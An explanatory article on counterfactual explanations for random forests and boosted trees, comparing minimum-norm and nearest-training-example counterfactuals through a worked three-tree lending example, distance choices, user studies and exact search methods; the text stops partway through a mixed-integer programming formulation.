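# Counterfactual explanations for tree ensembles: the closest point across the decision boundary or the nearest training example with the opposite prediction

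## Tree ensembles, counterfactuals and the two ways to find one

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a model to reach another decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that they would have received an offer with an annual income of £45,000 instead of the £30,000 they reported. The explanation does not describe how the model works internally.

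A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the best-known kinds, and both are widely used on tabular data such as credit files and medical records. There are two ways to find a counterfactual for such a model. One is to compute the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. The other is to search the training data for the most similar example with the opposite prediction. The computed counterfactual is never further from the input than the retrieved one, but it may combine values that no real person could have.

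The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no legally binding right to an explanation, and that conveying the internal state of a modern model to a layperson is extremely hard. They wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals anyway, so that people could understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before applying again. The idea came from philosophy, where David Lewis analysed sentences of the form "if A had been the case, B would have been" by asking what holds in the closest possible world in which A is true. The machine-learning version describes only how a model's output depends on its inputs, so it can be correct without anyone knowing what causes what. In an example adapted from the paper, if a model scored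 Capricorns higher than other people, a correct counterfactual could be a different birthday.

Wachter and colleagues point to earlier work by Martens and Provost, who removed words from documents until a classifier stopped marking a website as "adult". In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) trace the search for optimal changes for tree ensembles back to Cui and colleagues in 2015, two years before the loan example appeared.

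### From trees to regions

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds an output. Suppose a lender has a forest of three such trees. The features are age, years in the current job (tenure) and income in thousands, all whole numbers.

- Tree 1 approves if tenure is above 8.
- Tree 2 approves if income is above 45.
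- Tree 3 approves if tenure is above 6.5 or, failing that, if income is above 60.

The forest approves an application when at least two of its trees do. It is far smaller than any a bank would use, so readers can check every step by hand.

Tree 1 has two leaves, so it splits feature space (the space with one axis per feature) into two parts, tenure up to 8 and tenure above 8. Tree 3 has three leaves and splits the space into three parts: tenure above 6.5; tenure up to 6.5 with income above 60; and tenure up to 6.5 with income up to 60. Each part is a box with sides parallel to the axes. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2023) defines these boxes for any such tree. The tests on the path from the root to a leaf set a lower bound a and an upper bound b for each feature, and the leaf's box is the set of inputs x with a ≤ x ≤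 b. If no test on the path sets a bound, that bound is infinite. None of the lender's trees tests age, so every box spans the whole age axis.

An ensemble overlays these partitions. Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, and the inputs that reach the same combination of leaves form a region, which is the intersection of those leaves' boxes. Each tree's output is constant within a region, so the ensemble's output is too. If the T trees have L1, L2, …, LT leaves, there can be at most L1 · L2 · … · LT regions, which for the lender is 2 · 2 · 3 = 12. Five of the 12 combinations of leaves are empty, which leaves seven regions. For example, nobody can have a tenure above 8, as one leaf of Tree 1 requires, and also at most 6.5, as two leaves of Tree 3 require.

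| Tenure | Income | Trees that approve | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6.5 | up to 45 | none | reject |
| up to 6.5 | above 45, up to 60 | Tree 2 | reject |
| up to 6.5 | above 60 | Trees 2 and 3 | approve |
| above 6.5, up to 8 | up to 45 | Tree 3 | reject |
| above 6.5, up to 8 | above 45 | Trees 2 and 3 | approve |
| above 8 | up to 45 | Trees 1 and 3 | approve |
| above 8 | above 45 | all three | approve |

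If only the class matters, we can merge neighbouring regions that have the same class. The two approval regions with tenure above 8 form one larger box, and the two rejection regions with tenure up to 6.5 form another, which leaves five boxes. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) builds on the general fact that any tree ensemble is equivalent to a set of disjoint boxes, each with one class label. In the worst case, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the depth of the ensemble.

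Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted the nonempty regions of random forests they had trained on several small datasets. The counts stayed far below the upper bound but still passed a million after a handful of trees.

### From leaf values to a class

The splits determine where the regions are. The ensemble assigns each region a class by combining leaf values, and the common kinds of ensemble combine them differently.

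*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a forest in which each tree votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins. The lender's forest uses this rule, called hard voting. Soft voting keeps more of the information in each leaf by averaging the trees' class probabilities. If 55% of the training borrowers in a leaf repaid their loans, the leaf contributes 0.55 to approval instead of a whole vote. The random forest in the Python library scikit-learn uses soft voting, and the library's user guide, *Ensembles*, notes that this differs from Breiman's original.

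The two rules can disagree about the same trees. Let two trees put the probability of repayment at 0.55 and a third at 0.10. Hard voting approves by two votes to one. The average is 0.40, so soft voting rejects. Parmentier and Vidal cover both cases with one formula, in which the ensemble returns the class c that maximises

Σ_t w_t · F_tc(x),

where w_t is the weight of tree t and F_tc(x) is the value for class c in the leaf that x reaches. Hard voting restricts the leaf values to 0 and 1, and soft voting allows everything in between.

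Boosted trees add up scores. Each leaf holds a real number, possibly negative, and training adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the error of the sum so far. With two classes, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum z into a probability. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses the ordinary rule that a probability above 0.5 means acceptance. The sigmoid of zero is 0.5, so an input is accepted when its sum is positive. For example, scores of 0.8, −0.3 and −0.2 add up to 0.3, a probability of about 0.57, so the input is accepted although two of the three trees gave negative scores.

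*Introduction to Boosted Trees*, in the XGBoost manual, describes random forests and boosted trees as the same model, trained differently. This is nearly right for finding counterfactuals, since both divide the input space into boxes with constant output. But the search still has to combine the trees' outputs in the same way as the deployed model. A scikit-learn forest averages class probabilities, so a search that counts hard votes can return a point for which the forest's prediction hasn't changed.

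The lender's applicant is 22 years old, has been in the job for two years and earns 30. The training data contain four earlier borrowers, P1 to P4. Hard voting gives the following results.

| Case | Age | Tenure | Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 22 | 2 | 30 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| P1 | 31 | 9 | 42 | approve | reject | approve | approve |
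| P2 | 26 | 3 | 64 | reject | approve | approve | approve |
| P3 | 45 | 15 | 70 | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| P4 | 24 | 3 | 41 | reject | reject | reject | reject |

P4 is a mistake on the forest's part. All three trees reject, yet P4 repaid the loan.

### Why gradients do not help

Wachter and colleagues found their counterfactuals by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. They searched for the x' that minimises

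λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'),

where x is the original input, f the model's output, y' the output one would like to see and d a distance. They increased λ until the output came close enough to y'. The optimiser was Adam, a standard choice for neural networks, and they started it from several random points because descent can settle in a local minimum that is not the best one.

Gradient descent uses the gradient to find which small change of x' would improve the output. A tree ensemble's output is constant inside each region and jumps at the border, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. For example, every tree still rejects the applicant if their income rises from 30 to 31, or even to 45. Only the distance term has a slope, and descending it moves x' back towards x. An optimiser that started at the applicant's own values would therefore stay there.

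*FOCUS* (Lucic and Haned, 2019) replaces every split with a sigmoid centred on its threshold and runs gradient descent on this smooth approximation of the model. Methods that keep the exact model have to search its regions, which form a large but finite collection of boxes.

### One problem, two versions

Write x for the source instance, meaning the input whose prediction one wants to change, F for the class that the ensemble predicts, and y' for the desired class. The counterfactual problem is then

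minimise d(x, x') subject to F(x') = y'.

A point x' that satisfies the condition is valid. Optimisation papers often call such a point "feasible", but that word is better kept for feature values that could belong to a real case. The counterfactual is the point x', and the explanation is the difference between x and x'. For the lender, x is (22, 2, 30) and y' is approval. The distance d is an l1 distance, calculated here by dividing the absolute changes in age, tenure and income by 50, 40 and 100 respectively and adding the results.

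The formula does not specify where x' may come from. Dutta and colleagues define both the closest point across the decision boundary and the nearest training example with the opposite prediction, using the same distance and the same condition on the prediction.

- The *minimum-norm counterfactual* is the valid point closest to x anywhere in feature space. Dutta and colleagues call it the closest counterfactual.
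- The *nearest-example counterfactual* is the valid point closest to x among the members of the training set. Their name for it is the closest data-support counterfactual.

The minimum-norm counterfactual is never farther away than the nearest-example counterfactual, because every training example is also a point in feature space. To find it, one has to know the splits and consider every region with the desired class, of which there are four in the lender's case. One can find the nearest-example counterfactual without knowing the splits, by running the forest on the training set and measuring the distance to each example it approves. In the lender's case, the only such examples are P1, P2 and P3.

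P4 is not a candidate because the forest rejects its profile, a tenure of 3 and an income of 41. But P4 repaid, and training sets normally include true outcomes, so a programmer could easily filter on those instead and keep P4. The applicant would then hear, wrongly, that this profile leads to approval. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada therefore specify that this kind of search should use data labelled by the forest, not by the ground truth.

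Both versions can take further conditions. Parmentier and Vidal include them in the problem definition, requiring x' to be plausible given the data and reachable by the person. Either version can also return several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues thought that several close counterfactuals would often be more informative to a person than the closest one, which might depend on a fact she cannot change.

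### The kinship with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a human to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. To construct one, an attacker uses a similar formula, also looking for a small change to x that produces a different prediction. Wachter and colleagues called the definition behind DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, "a counterfactual by a different name". Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada likewise describe counterfactuals and adversarial examples as formally equivalent.

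Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that the algorithms for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples also overlap. Where a model's score is locally linear, the method of Wachter and colleagues, with suitable parameters, returns the same point as a standard adversarial attack, either DeepFool or the one by Carlini and Wagner. The shared problem statement carries over to forests, but the proof does not carry over directly because it relies on the slope of the score, which a forest lacks.

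The two groups want different things from a solution. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attackers as seeking an imperceptible change, often one well past the decision boundary so that the model is confidently wrong. They rarely care whether the altered input resembles real data or whether a person could make the change. A lender explaining a refusal needs the applicant to notice the change and, preferably, to be able to make it.

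Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples also differ in definition. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning, because a reader learns something from a change in income but not from a change in the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that people also attack models of tabular data, for instance by altering features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. Freiesleben instead distinguishes the two by error, since the model must misclassify an adversarial example but may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. On this account, a classifier that never errs would have no adversarial examples, but one could still find counterfactuals by looking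 for the nearest input that it puts in another class.

Freiesleben uses a loan application to illustrate the difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. If an applicant learns that she would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan, she has been given a counterfactual. If she gets the loan by declaring two more pets than she owns, she has used an adversarial example, because only the information on her form has changed.

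This seems correct as a point about definitions, but it is harder to apply to a computed point. Misclassification requires a true label, and nobody knows whether a hypothetical borrower would have repaid. Freiesleben acknowledges that some inputs have no true label. The definition is easier to apply to the nearest training example, because the lender's files normally show whether that borrower repaid, so one can check whether the forest approved someone who later defaulted.

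A minimum-norm search with no added constraints is the same computation that an attacker would run. Whether its output helps an applicant depends on the constraints and the distance d. Wachter and colleagues attribute much of the problem of unhelpful results to the distance. The standard attacks of the time mostly favoured small changes to many features, whereas a person who has to act on the answer is helped more by a change to one or two.

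## Measuring closeness with l1 distance

The minimum-norm and nearest-example counterfactuals both minimise d(x, x'), so both depend on how one measures distance. The usual choice is the weighted l1 distance, or Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes feature by feature:

d(x, x') = Σ_k w_k · |x_k − x'_k|.

The weight w_k is the amount that a one-unit change in feature k adds to the distance. It is usually 1/s_k, where s_k measures how widely the feature varies. With the lender's divisors of 50, 40 and 100, a ten-year increase in age adds 0.2 to the distance and a 10,000 increase in income adds 0.1.

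Wachter and colleagues support l1 distance partly with a statistical argument. A counterfactual can help someone check their file for mistakes, and Wachter and colleagues thought it sensible to model such mistakes as independent draws from a Laplace distribution, which allows for the occasional large error. Under that model, the most likely set of mistakes is the one with the smallest l1 distance. Parmentier and Vidal used l1 distance with equal weights for the more practical reason that all four forest algorithms they were comparing could handle it.

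### Scaling the features

Without scaling, the l1 distance depends on the units. P1 differs from the applicant by 9 years of age, 7 years of tenure and 12 thousand pounds of income, for a distance of 28. P2 differs by 4, 1 and 34, for a distance of 39, so P1 is nearer. If the lender recorded income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the distances would be 12,016 and 34,005, and age and tenure would hardly affect them.

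There are three common choices for s_k:

- The range is the largest value of the feature minus the smallest. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe l1 distance normalised in this way as the most common measure of proximity.
- The standard deviation is the usual statistical measure of spread.
- The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median: MAD_k = median_j |X_jk − median_l X_lk|, where X_jk is the value of feature k for training example j.

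Wachter and colleagues proposed scaling by the MAD as a first choice, to be refined for the task at hand. They preferred the MAD to the standard deviation because outliers affect it less. With this scaling, if a feature varies a lot in the data, x' can differ a lot in that feature and still count as close.

They also showed how much scaling matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a GPA of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared Euclidean distance, the answer was a GPA of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6, although GPAs normally stop at about 4. GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores, so a rise of 5.7 counted as a small change. With each feature scaled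 by its standard deviation, the answer was a GPA of 2.9 and a score of 34.1. With l1 distance scaled by the MAD, the GPA stayed at 2.7 and the score rose to 34.9.

In the lender's case, which borrower is nearest depends on the choice of scale. The lender divides each feature by a round figure for its span. The last three rows of the table instead use divisors calculated from P1 to P4.

| Scale | Age | Tenure | Income | l1 to P1 | l1 to P2 | Nearest |
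|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 39 | P1 |
| the lender's divisors | 50 | 40 | 100 | 0.475 | 0.445 | P2 |
| range | 21 | 12 | 29 | 1.43 | 1.45 | P1 |
| standard deviation | 8.2 | 5.0 | 12.9 | 3.43 | 3.32 | P2 |
| MAD | 3.5 | 3 | 11.5 | 5.95 | 4.43 | P2 |

Distances are comparable only within a row. Four borrowers are far too few to estimate a spread from, but near-ties like these can occur in large files too, and then the choice of scale determines which borrower is nearest. P3 is not in the table because it is further from the applicant than P1 and P2 in every feature, so no choice of positive weights makes it the nearest.

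Range scaling depends only on a feature's smallest and largest values, so one unusual borrower can change every distance. If somebody with an income of 1,000 thousand joined the files and the lender raised the income divisor from 100 to 1,000, P2's income gap would add 0.034 to its distance instead of 0.34, even though closing that gap means more than doubling one's income. P2's total would fall to 0.139, compared with 0.367 for P1.

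A single outlier barely changes the MAD, but the MAD is zero if more than half of the borrowers share the same value, as they may for the number of past defaults. Such features need another divisor because dividing by zero is undefined.

### Directions and categories

Some changes are harder in one direction than in the other. Asking for a smaller loan is easy, for example, while qualifying for a larger one is not. Parmentier and Vidal therefore give each numerical feature a weight c⁺ for increases and a weight c⁻ for decreases. Its cost is then

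c⁺ · max(x'_k − x_k, 0) + c⁻ · max(x_k − x'_k, 0).

Strictly speaking, the sum is no longer a distance, because it may be larger from x to x' than from x' to x. Both kinds of search still work as long as the programmer measures from the applicant to the candidate.

Categorical features such as employment type have no natural numerical differences to add up. Gower distance handles mixed data by averaging one term per feature. A numerical feature contributes its absolute change divided by its range, and a categorical feature contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. When all features are numerical, Gower distance is range-scaled l1 distance divided by the number of features, so the two distances rank candidates in the same order.

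Under Gower distance, a change of category adds as much distance as crossing the whole range of a numerical feature. If the lender's form also asked for employment type, moving from the private to the public sector would add as much distance as earning another 100,000. People may weigh such changes quite differently. One participant in the study by Choudhury and colleagues would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than have asked for a smaller loan. Parmentier and Vidal's cost function resembles Gower distance but lets the user set a separate cost for each category, normally zero for the current one.

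Software often stores a categorical feature as one column of zeros and ones per possible value, which is called one-hot encoding. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada encoded the Adult income dataset this way, which turned its 12 attributes into 102. A move from the private to the public sector then changes two columns, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Plain l1 distance counts both changes, so the move adds 2 to the distance, while changing a yes-or-no feature stored in a single column adds 1. Halving the weight of the one-hot columns corrects this.

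### The distance from a point to a box

Finding the nearest example requires only distances between points, but the minimum-norm search requires the distance from a point to a whole region. The region is a box with bounds a and b, so we can compute this distance one feature at a time.

- If x_k is below a_k, the feature has to rise by at least a_k − x_k.
- If x_k is above b_k, it has to fall by at least x_k − b_k.
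- If x_k lies between the bounds, it can stay where it is.

The differences a_k − x_k and x_k − b_k are never both positive, so max(a_k − x_k, 0) + max(x_k − b_k, 0) gives the smallest sufficient move in all three cases. In a box, the value of one feature does not restrict the others, so all of these smallest moves can be made together. The l1 distance to the box is therefore

d(x, box) = Σ_k w_k · [max(a_k − x_k, 0) + max(x_k − b_k, 0)].

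Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada give this formula without weights and note that rescaling the features has the same effect as weighting them. If the weights depend on the direction of change, c⁺ multiplies the first maximum and c⁻ the second.

Take the lender's approval region with tenure above 6.5 and up to 8, and income above 45. In whole numbers, tenure must be 7 or 8 and income at least 46, while age can take any value. The applicant has a tenure of 2 and an income of 30, so tenure has to rise by 5 and income by 16. The distance is 5/40 + 16/100 = 0.285, and the nearest point in the region is (22, 7, 46).

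In general, the nearest point in the box sets each feature to the median of a_k, b_k and x_k, which is the smallest change that brings the feature into the box's range. This point is therefore nearest under every separable distance, meaning one that adds up a separate term for each feature, provided that each term grows with the size of the change. Weighted l1 distance and squared l2 distance (the sum of the squared changes) are both separable. Ordinary l2 or Euclidean distance is the square root of squared l2 distance, so it has the same nearest point. The l0 distance, which counts how many features change, is also smallest at this point, although other points in the box may tie with it.

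*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the intervals between a forest's thresholds. Under an l_p-type objective, moving a feature value into an interval adds the gap between the original value and the interval's nearer end, raised to the power p. Changing the norm mostly means changing these amounts in the program.

### What the norm changes

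Within a given box, l1 and l2 give the same counterfactual, but the nearest box can depend on which distance is used. For example, suppose an input can reach the desired class by changing either one scaled feature by 0.15 or two by 0.10 each. The single change is shorter under l1 (0.15 against 0.20), while the pair of changes is shorter under l2 (about 0.14 against 0.15).

| Move | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|
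| 0.15 in one feature | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 in each of two features | 0.20 | 0.141 |

The single move is shorter under l1, but the double move is shorter under l2. Splitting a change equally over n features leaves its l1 length the same but divides its l2 length by √n. Compared with l1, l2 therefore favours boxes that need small changes to several features.

This is the usual argument that l1 produces sparse counterfactuals, in which few features change. Wachter and colleagues found that it did so for a neural network that estimated diabetes risk from eight variables. Of the three counterfactuals they print, two change only the insulin level and one changes both insulin and glucose.

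The advantage of l1 is probably smaller for forests than for neural networks. In a smooth model, the l2-nearest counterfactual usually makes at least a small change to every feature that affects the score. In a forest, every feature already within the box's bounds keeps its value, whatever the norm. Even a search that minimizes l2 distance would leave the applicant's age at 22, because none of the trees tests age.

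Using l1 distance does not make the answer sparse when the candidates are real examples. A search over boxes can leave a feature at the applicant's own value, but a past borrower's values are all fixed. P1, P2 and P3 each differ from the applicant in all three features, so each has an l0 distance of 3. The l1 distance can still rank them, but it cannot remove P1's extra nine years of age, which have nothing to do with the forest's decision.

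These irrelevant differences probably add relatively more to the distance under l1 than under l2. On a climate dataset with 18 features, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada compared the nearest real example with a point computed inside a box. The example was on average 1.23 times as far away under l2 and 2.67 times as far under l1. The ratio was also larger under l1 on their other classification datasets.

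The norm also affects which borrower is nearest to the lender's applicant:

| Candidate | Age | Tenure | Income | Scaled l1 | Scaled l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.120 | 0.475 | 0.278 |
| P2 | 0.080 | 0.025 | 0.340 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| P3 | 0.460 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 1.185 | 0.691 |

Most of P2's distance comes from income, and squaring makes that large difference dominate the total. P1's differences are more even, so P1 becomes the nearest under l2. The choice of distance matters to the applicant because P1 has a long tenure and a moderate income, while P2 earns more than twice as much as the applicant after three years in the job.

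### The case for other distances

Researchers have not settled on l1. Choudhury and colleagues call it the typical choice, but *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists weighted l_p distances as common and singles out l2. The review also finds that the choice of distance significantly affects results. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) uses l2 because it is widely used in the field, and leaves richer measures of effort to later work.

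l0 favors short lists of changes, which are easier to understand and carry out. But it ignores the size of each change, so raising one's income by 1,000 counts the same as raising it by a million. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recommend changes to people, therefore reports l0 and l2 separately. *Unifying VXAI* describes l1 as a bridge between making few changes and making small ones, since it depends on the size of the changes and also tends to keep their number down. Because l1 alone doesn't show how many features changed, it makes sense to report that number too.

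The l2 distance suits cases where each further change to a feature is harder than the last. For example, an applicant might be able to raise their income moderately and stay in the job a few more years, but be unable to double their income. In that case, l2 ranks P1 and P2 more sensibly than l1 does. Some solvers need more computation with l2, because squared distances turn Parmentier and Vidal's linear program into a quadratic one.

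Neither l1 nor l2 accounts for correlations between features. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method naively treats variables as independent. Suppose the lender stored monthly income next to annual income and scaled both by their ranges. Every difference in income would then count twice. P1's distance would rise from 0.475 to 0.595 and P2's from 0.445 to 0.785, so P1 would become the nearest although the borrowers had not changed.

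Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Its square is (x − x')ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x'), where S is the covariance matrix of the features. Differences that follow the usual correlations count for less than differences that go against them. According to Parmentier and Vidal, Cui and colleagues used it in their 2015 work on forests.

Mahalanobis distance is not separable, so the median rule for boxes fails. Suppose age and tenure have a correlation of 0.8, and a box requires one more standard deviation of tenure but sets no limits on age. If only tenure changes, the Mahalanobis distance is 1.67. If age also rises by 0.8 standard deviations, the distance falls to 1. The applicant is therefore older at the nearest point, which is more realistic because nobody gains years of tenure without ageing. However, this counterfactual changes more features and is harder to find. The covariance matrix also has no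 inverse if one column duplicates another or a full set of one-hot columns always adds up to 1, so one has to remove the redundant columns first.

### Distance and effort

Many papers treat distance as a cost function, a measure of the effort a change would take. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) observed that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions, either computationally or from a human perspective. They proposed four metrics for checking whether the popular ones meet the minimal requirements of a meaningful distance.

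Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, found no correlation among 362 participants between the distance of a suggested change and whether they accepted it. Willingness to act was highest at the smallest distance and otherwise roughly constant. If this holds generally, distance is useful for identifying a very easy change but not for ranking the rest.

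Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, asked 14 language models a similar question, having them rate how willing they would be to act on suggested changes. The ratings followed l1 distance much more closely for some models than for others, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. The models stood in for people, and Kenny and colleagues do not expect such tests to replace user studies.

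In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked about perceived quality instead of effort. Their 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for XGBoost models on qualities such as plausibility, understandability and satisfaction. Across all three datasets together, neither l1 distance nor the number of changed features correlated noticeably with the combined rating (|r| below 0.1).

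Results differed between datasets. For a model that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, several measures, including l1 distance and sparsity, correlated negatively with satisfaction and other ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. Because 1 was the best rating on their form and 4 the worst, that interpretation is correct only if they reversed the scale before calculating the correlations, which they do not mention doing. The overall correlation is weak whether or not they reversed it. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects within a dataset.

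Results from Choudhury and colleagues suggest that much of the problem lies in the weights. In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers chose between pairs of counterfactuals for rejected loan applications. In each pair, one option was nearer under plain range-scaled l1 distance and the other under l1 with weights the researchers had set. The workers chose the option with the smaller plain distance in 63.81% of cases. This is only modestly better than chance, and it means that the researchers' weights predicted the workers' choices less well than no weights. People also disagreed about which features they would rather change.

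In the main study, the researchers estimated weights for each of 41 participants from 25 pairwise choices. In a second session, participants preferred the option nearer under their own weights to the one nearer under plain l1 in 80.2% of cases. A weighted sum of changes can therefore describe people's choices fairly well if the weights are fitted to each person. However, all the participants were only imagining themselves as applicants, and the loan model had just five features.

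The interview participants also had limits, which no set of weights can capture. One ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments. Another did not think their income could rise by more than 20% without a change of job. Under l1, a change just beyond such a limit adds only a little more to the distance than one just below it. Choudhury and colleagues therefore proposed a model that first discards every option that exceeds a limit and then picks the nearest of the rest under the person's own weights. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly, though they tested it on the data they had used to develop it.

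Limits like these are easy to add to both kinds of search. The search for the minimum-norm counterfactual narrows each box to the values the person would accept and uses the same distance formula. The search for the nearest example excludes borrowers who exceed a limit, which may leave nobody. If the lender's applicant would not accept an income rise of more than 20%, the highest acceptable income would be 36, which would exclude P1, P2 and P3 because they all earn more.

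## Computing the closest point across the decision boundary

The output of a tree ensemble changes only where a feature crosses a threshold, so a search for the minimum-norm counterfactual does not have to try every possible value. Exact methods organise the search differently, but they all carry out these steps in some form:

1. Collect the ensemble's thresholds and cut each feature into the intervals between them.
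2. Choose one leaf in each tree.
3. Require the leaves to be consistent, meaning that some input reaches all of them.
4. Require the chosen leaves to give the desired class the highest total.
5. Among the remaining choices, take the one whose box is nearest to x and return the nearest point in that box.

The lender's trees test tenure at 6.5 and 8 and income at 45 and 60. This gives three intervals for tenure, three for income and one for age. Four of the seven consistent combinations of leaves win at least two votes:

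| Trees that approve | Smallest change for the applicant | l1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | tenure from 2 to 9 | 0.175 |
| 2 and 3 | tenure from 2 to 7, income from 30 to 46 | 0.285 |
| 2 and 3 | income from 30 to 61 | 0.31 |
| all three | tenure from 2 to 9, income from 30 to 46 | 0.335 |

The minimum-norm counterfactual is therefore (22, 9, 30), and the explanation is that seven more years in the job would have led to approval. A 22-year-old with nine years of tenure would have started the job at 13, but none of the five steps excludes such a point.

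### Why large forests are hard to search

For a single tree, one can measure the distance to every leaf's box and take the nearest leaf with the desired class. This is quick because a tree rarely has more than several hundred leaves. But a forest of a hundred trees of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves per tree, and so up to 32^100, or about 10^150, combinations of one leaf per tree. Most of these combinations are empty, but no computer could list them all to find out which.

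Cui and colleagues proved in 2015 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Turning 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a forest shows why it is hard. A 3-SAT formula consists of m clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For each clause, the forest has a small tree that tests the clause's three variables and votes for approval if the clause is true. Another m − 1 trees always vote for rejection. The forest has 2m − 1 trees, so approval takes m votes, which must come from all m clause trees. An approved input therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so even deciding whether any counterfactual exists is as hard as 3-SAT.

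This construction needs many features. With a fixed number of features, the number of interval combinations grows only polynomially with the number of thresholds. Real forests also have far more structure than the worst case, and exact solvers often finish in seconds.

### Feature Tweaking and FOCUS

Before fast exact methods existed, most programmers used heuristics such as Feature Tweaking (Tolomei et al., 2017), which works through the trees one at a time. For each leaf that gives the desired class, it changes x just enough to reach that leaf, passing each threshold by a small amount ε. It then returns the candidate closest to x among those that change the whole forest's prediction.

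For the lender's applicant, Feature Tweaking produces four candidates. A tenure of 9 wins the votes of Trees 1 and 3, and an income of 61 wins those of Trees 2 and 3. An income of 46 wins only one vote, as does a tenure of 7, so neither is valid. Feature Tweaking returns the tenure of 9, which happens to be the optimum. It cannot return a tenure of 7 with an income of 46, because that point combines changes aimed at two different trees. If Tree 1 required a tenure above 16 instead of 8, this combination would be the nearest valid point, at 0.285, but Feature Tweaking would return the income of 61, at 0.31.

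The problem gets worse with more trees, because a change that makes one tree predict the desired class rarely makes half of the others predict it too. Parmentier and Vidal ran Feature Tweaking on forests of 100 trees of depth 5, with 20 inputs from each of eight datasets. On six datasets, the total l1 distance from the inputs to the points it found was 1.4 to 31.7 times the optimum. It found no valid point on the other two.

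FOCUS deals with all the trees at once. In their smooth approximation of the forest, Lucic and colleagues replace the test of whether tenure is above 8 with

1 / (1 + e^(−σ · (tenure − 8))),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Multiplying these values along the path to a leaf gives the degree to which an input reaches it. A large σ makes the approximation accurate but almost flat away from the threshold, while a small σ gives the optimiser a useful slope on a less accurate model. The smooth model only supplies the direction of each step. The original ensemble determines whether the prediction has changed, and once it has, the optimiser just reduces the distance.

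After tuning, FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every input in all 42 of Lucic and colleagues' experimental settings. They compared it with Feature Tweaking in 36 settings, and its mean distance was significantly smaller in 20 and significantly larger in eight. Under l1 distance, neither method was clearly better. They removed all categorical features from the data before running the experiments. FOCUS searches by gradient descent, which gives no lower bound on the distance, so someone using it cannot tell whether a much closer valid point exists.

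### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the minimum. It then splits the problem into cases until the best solution it has found matches the bound, which proves that solution optimal.

Parmentier and Vidal's program, OCEAN, represents the path through each tree as a flow. One unit enters at the root, and the flow into a node equals the sum of the flows to its two children:

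y_root = 1 and y_v = y_left(v) + y_right(v).

At each depth d of tree t, a yes-or-no variable λ_td sends the flow left or right:

Σ_v y_left(v) ≤ λ_td and Σ_v y_right(v) ≤ 1 − λ_td,

where the sums run over the splits at that depth. If λ_td is 1, nothing can go right, and if it is 0, nothing can go left. The whole unit therefore ends up in a single leaf, although the y variables are formally allowed to be fractions. A forest of 100 trees of depth 5 needs 500 of these yes-or-no variables, compared with up to 3,200 if there were one for every leaf. Earlier programs had one for every leaf and more for the feature values.

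The desired class c* wins if its score exceeds the others:

z_c = Σ_t Σ_v w_t · p_tvc · y_tv, with z_c* > z_c for every other class c.

Here w_t is the weight of tree t and p_tvc is the value for class c in leaf v.

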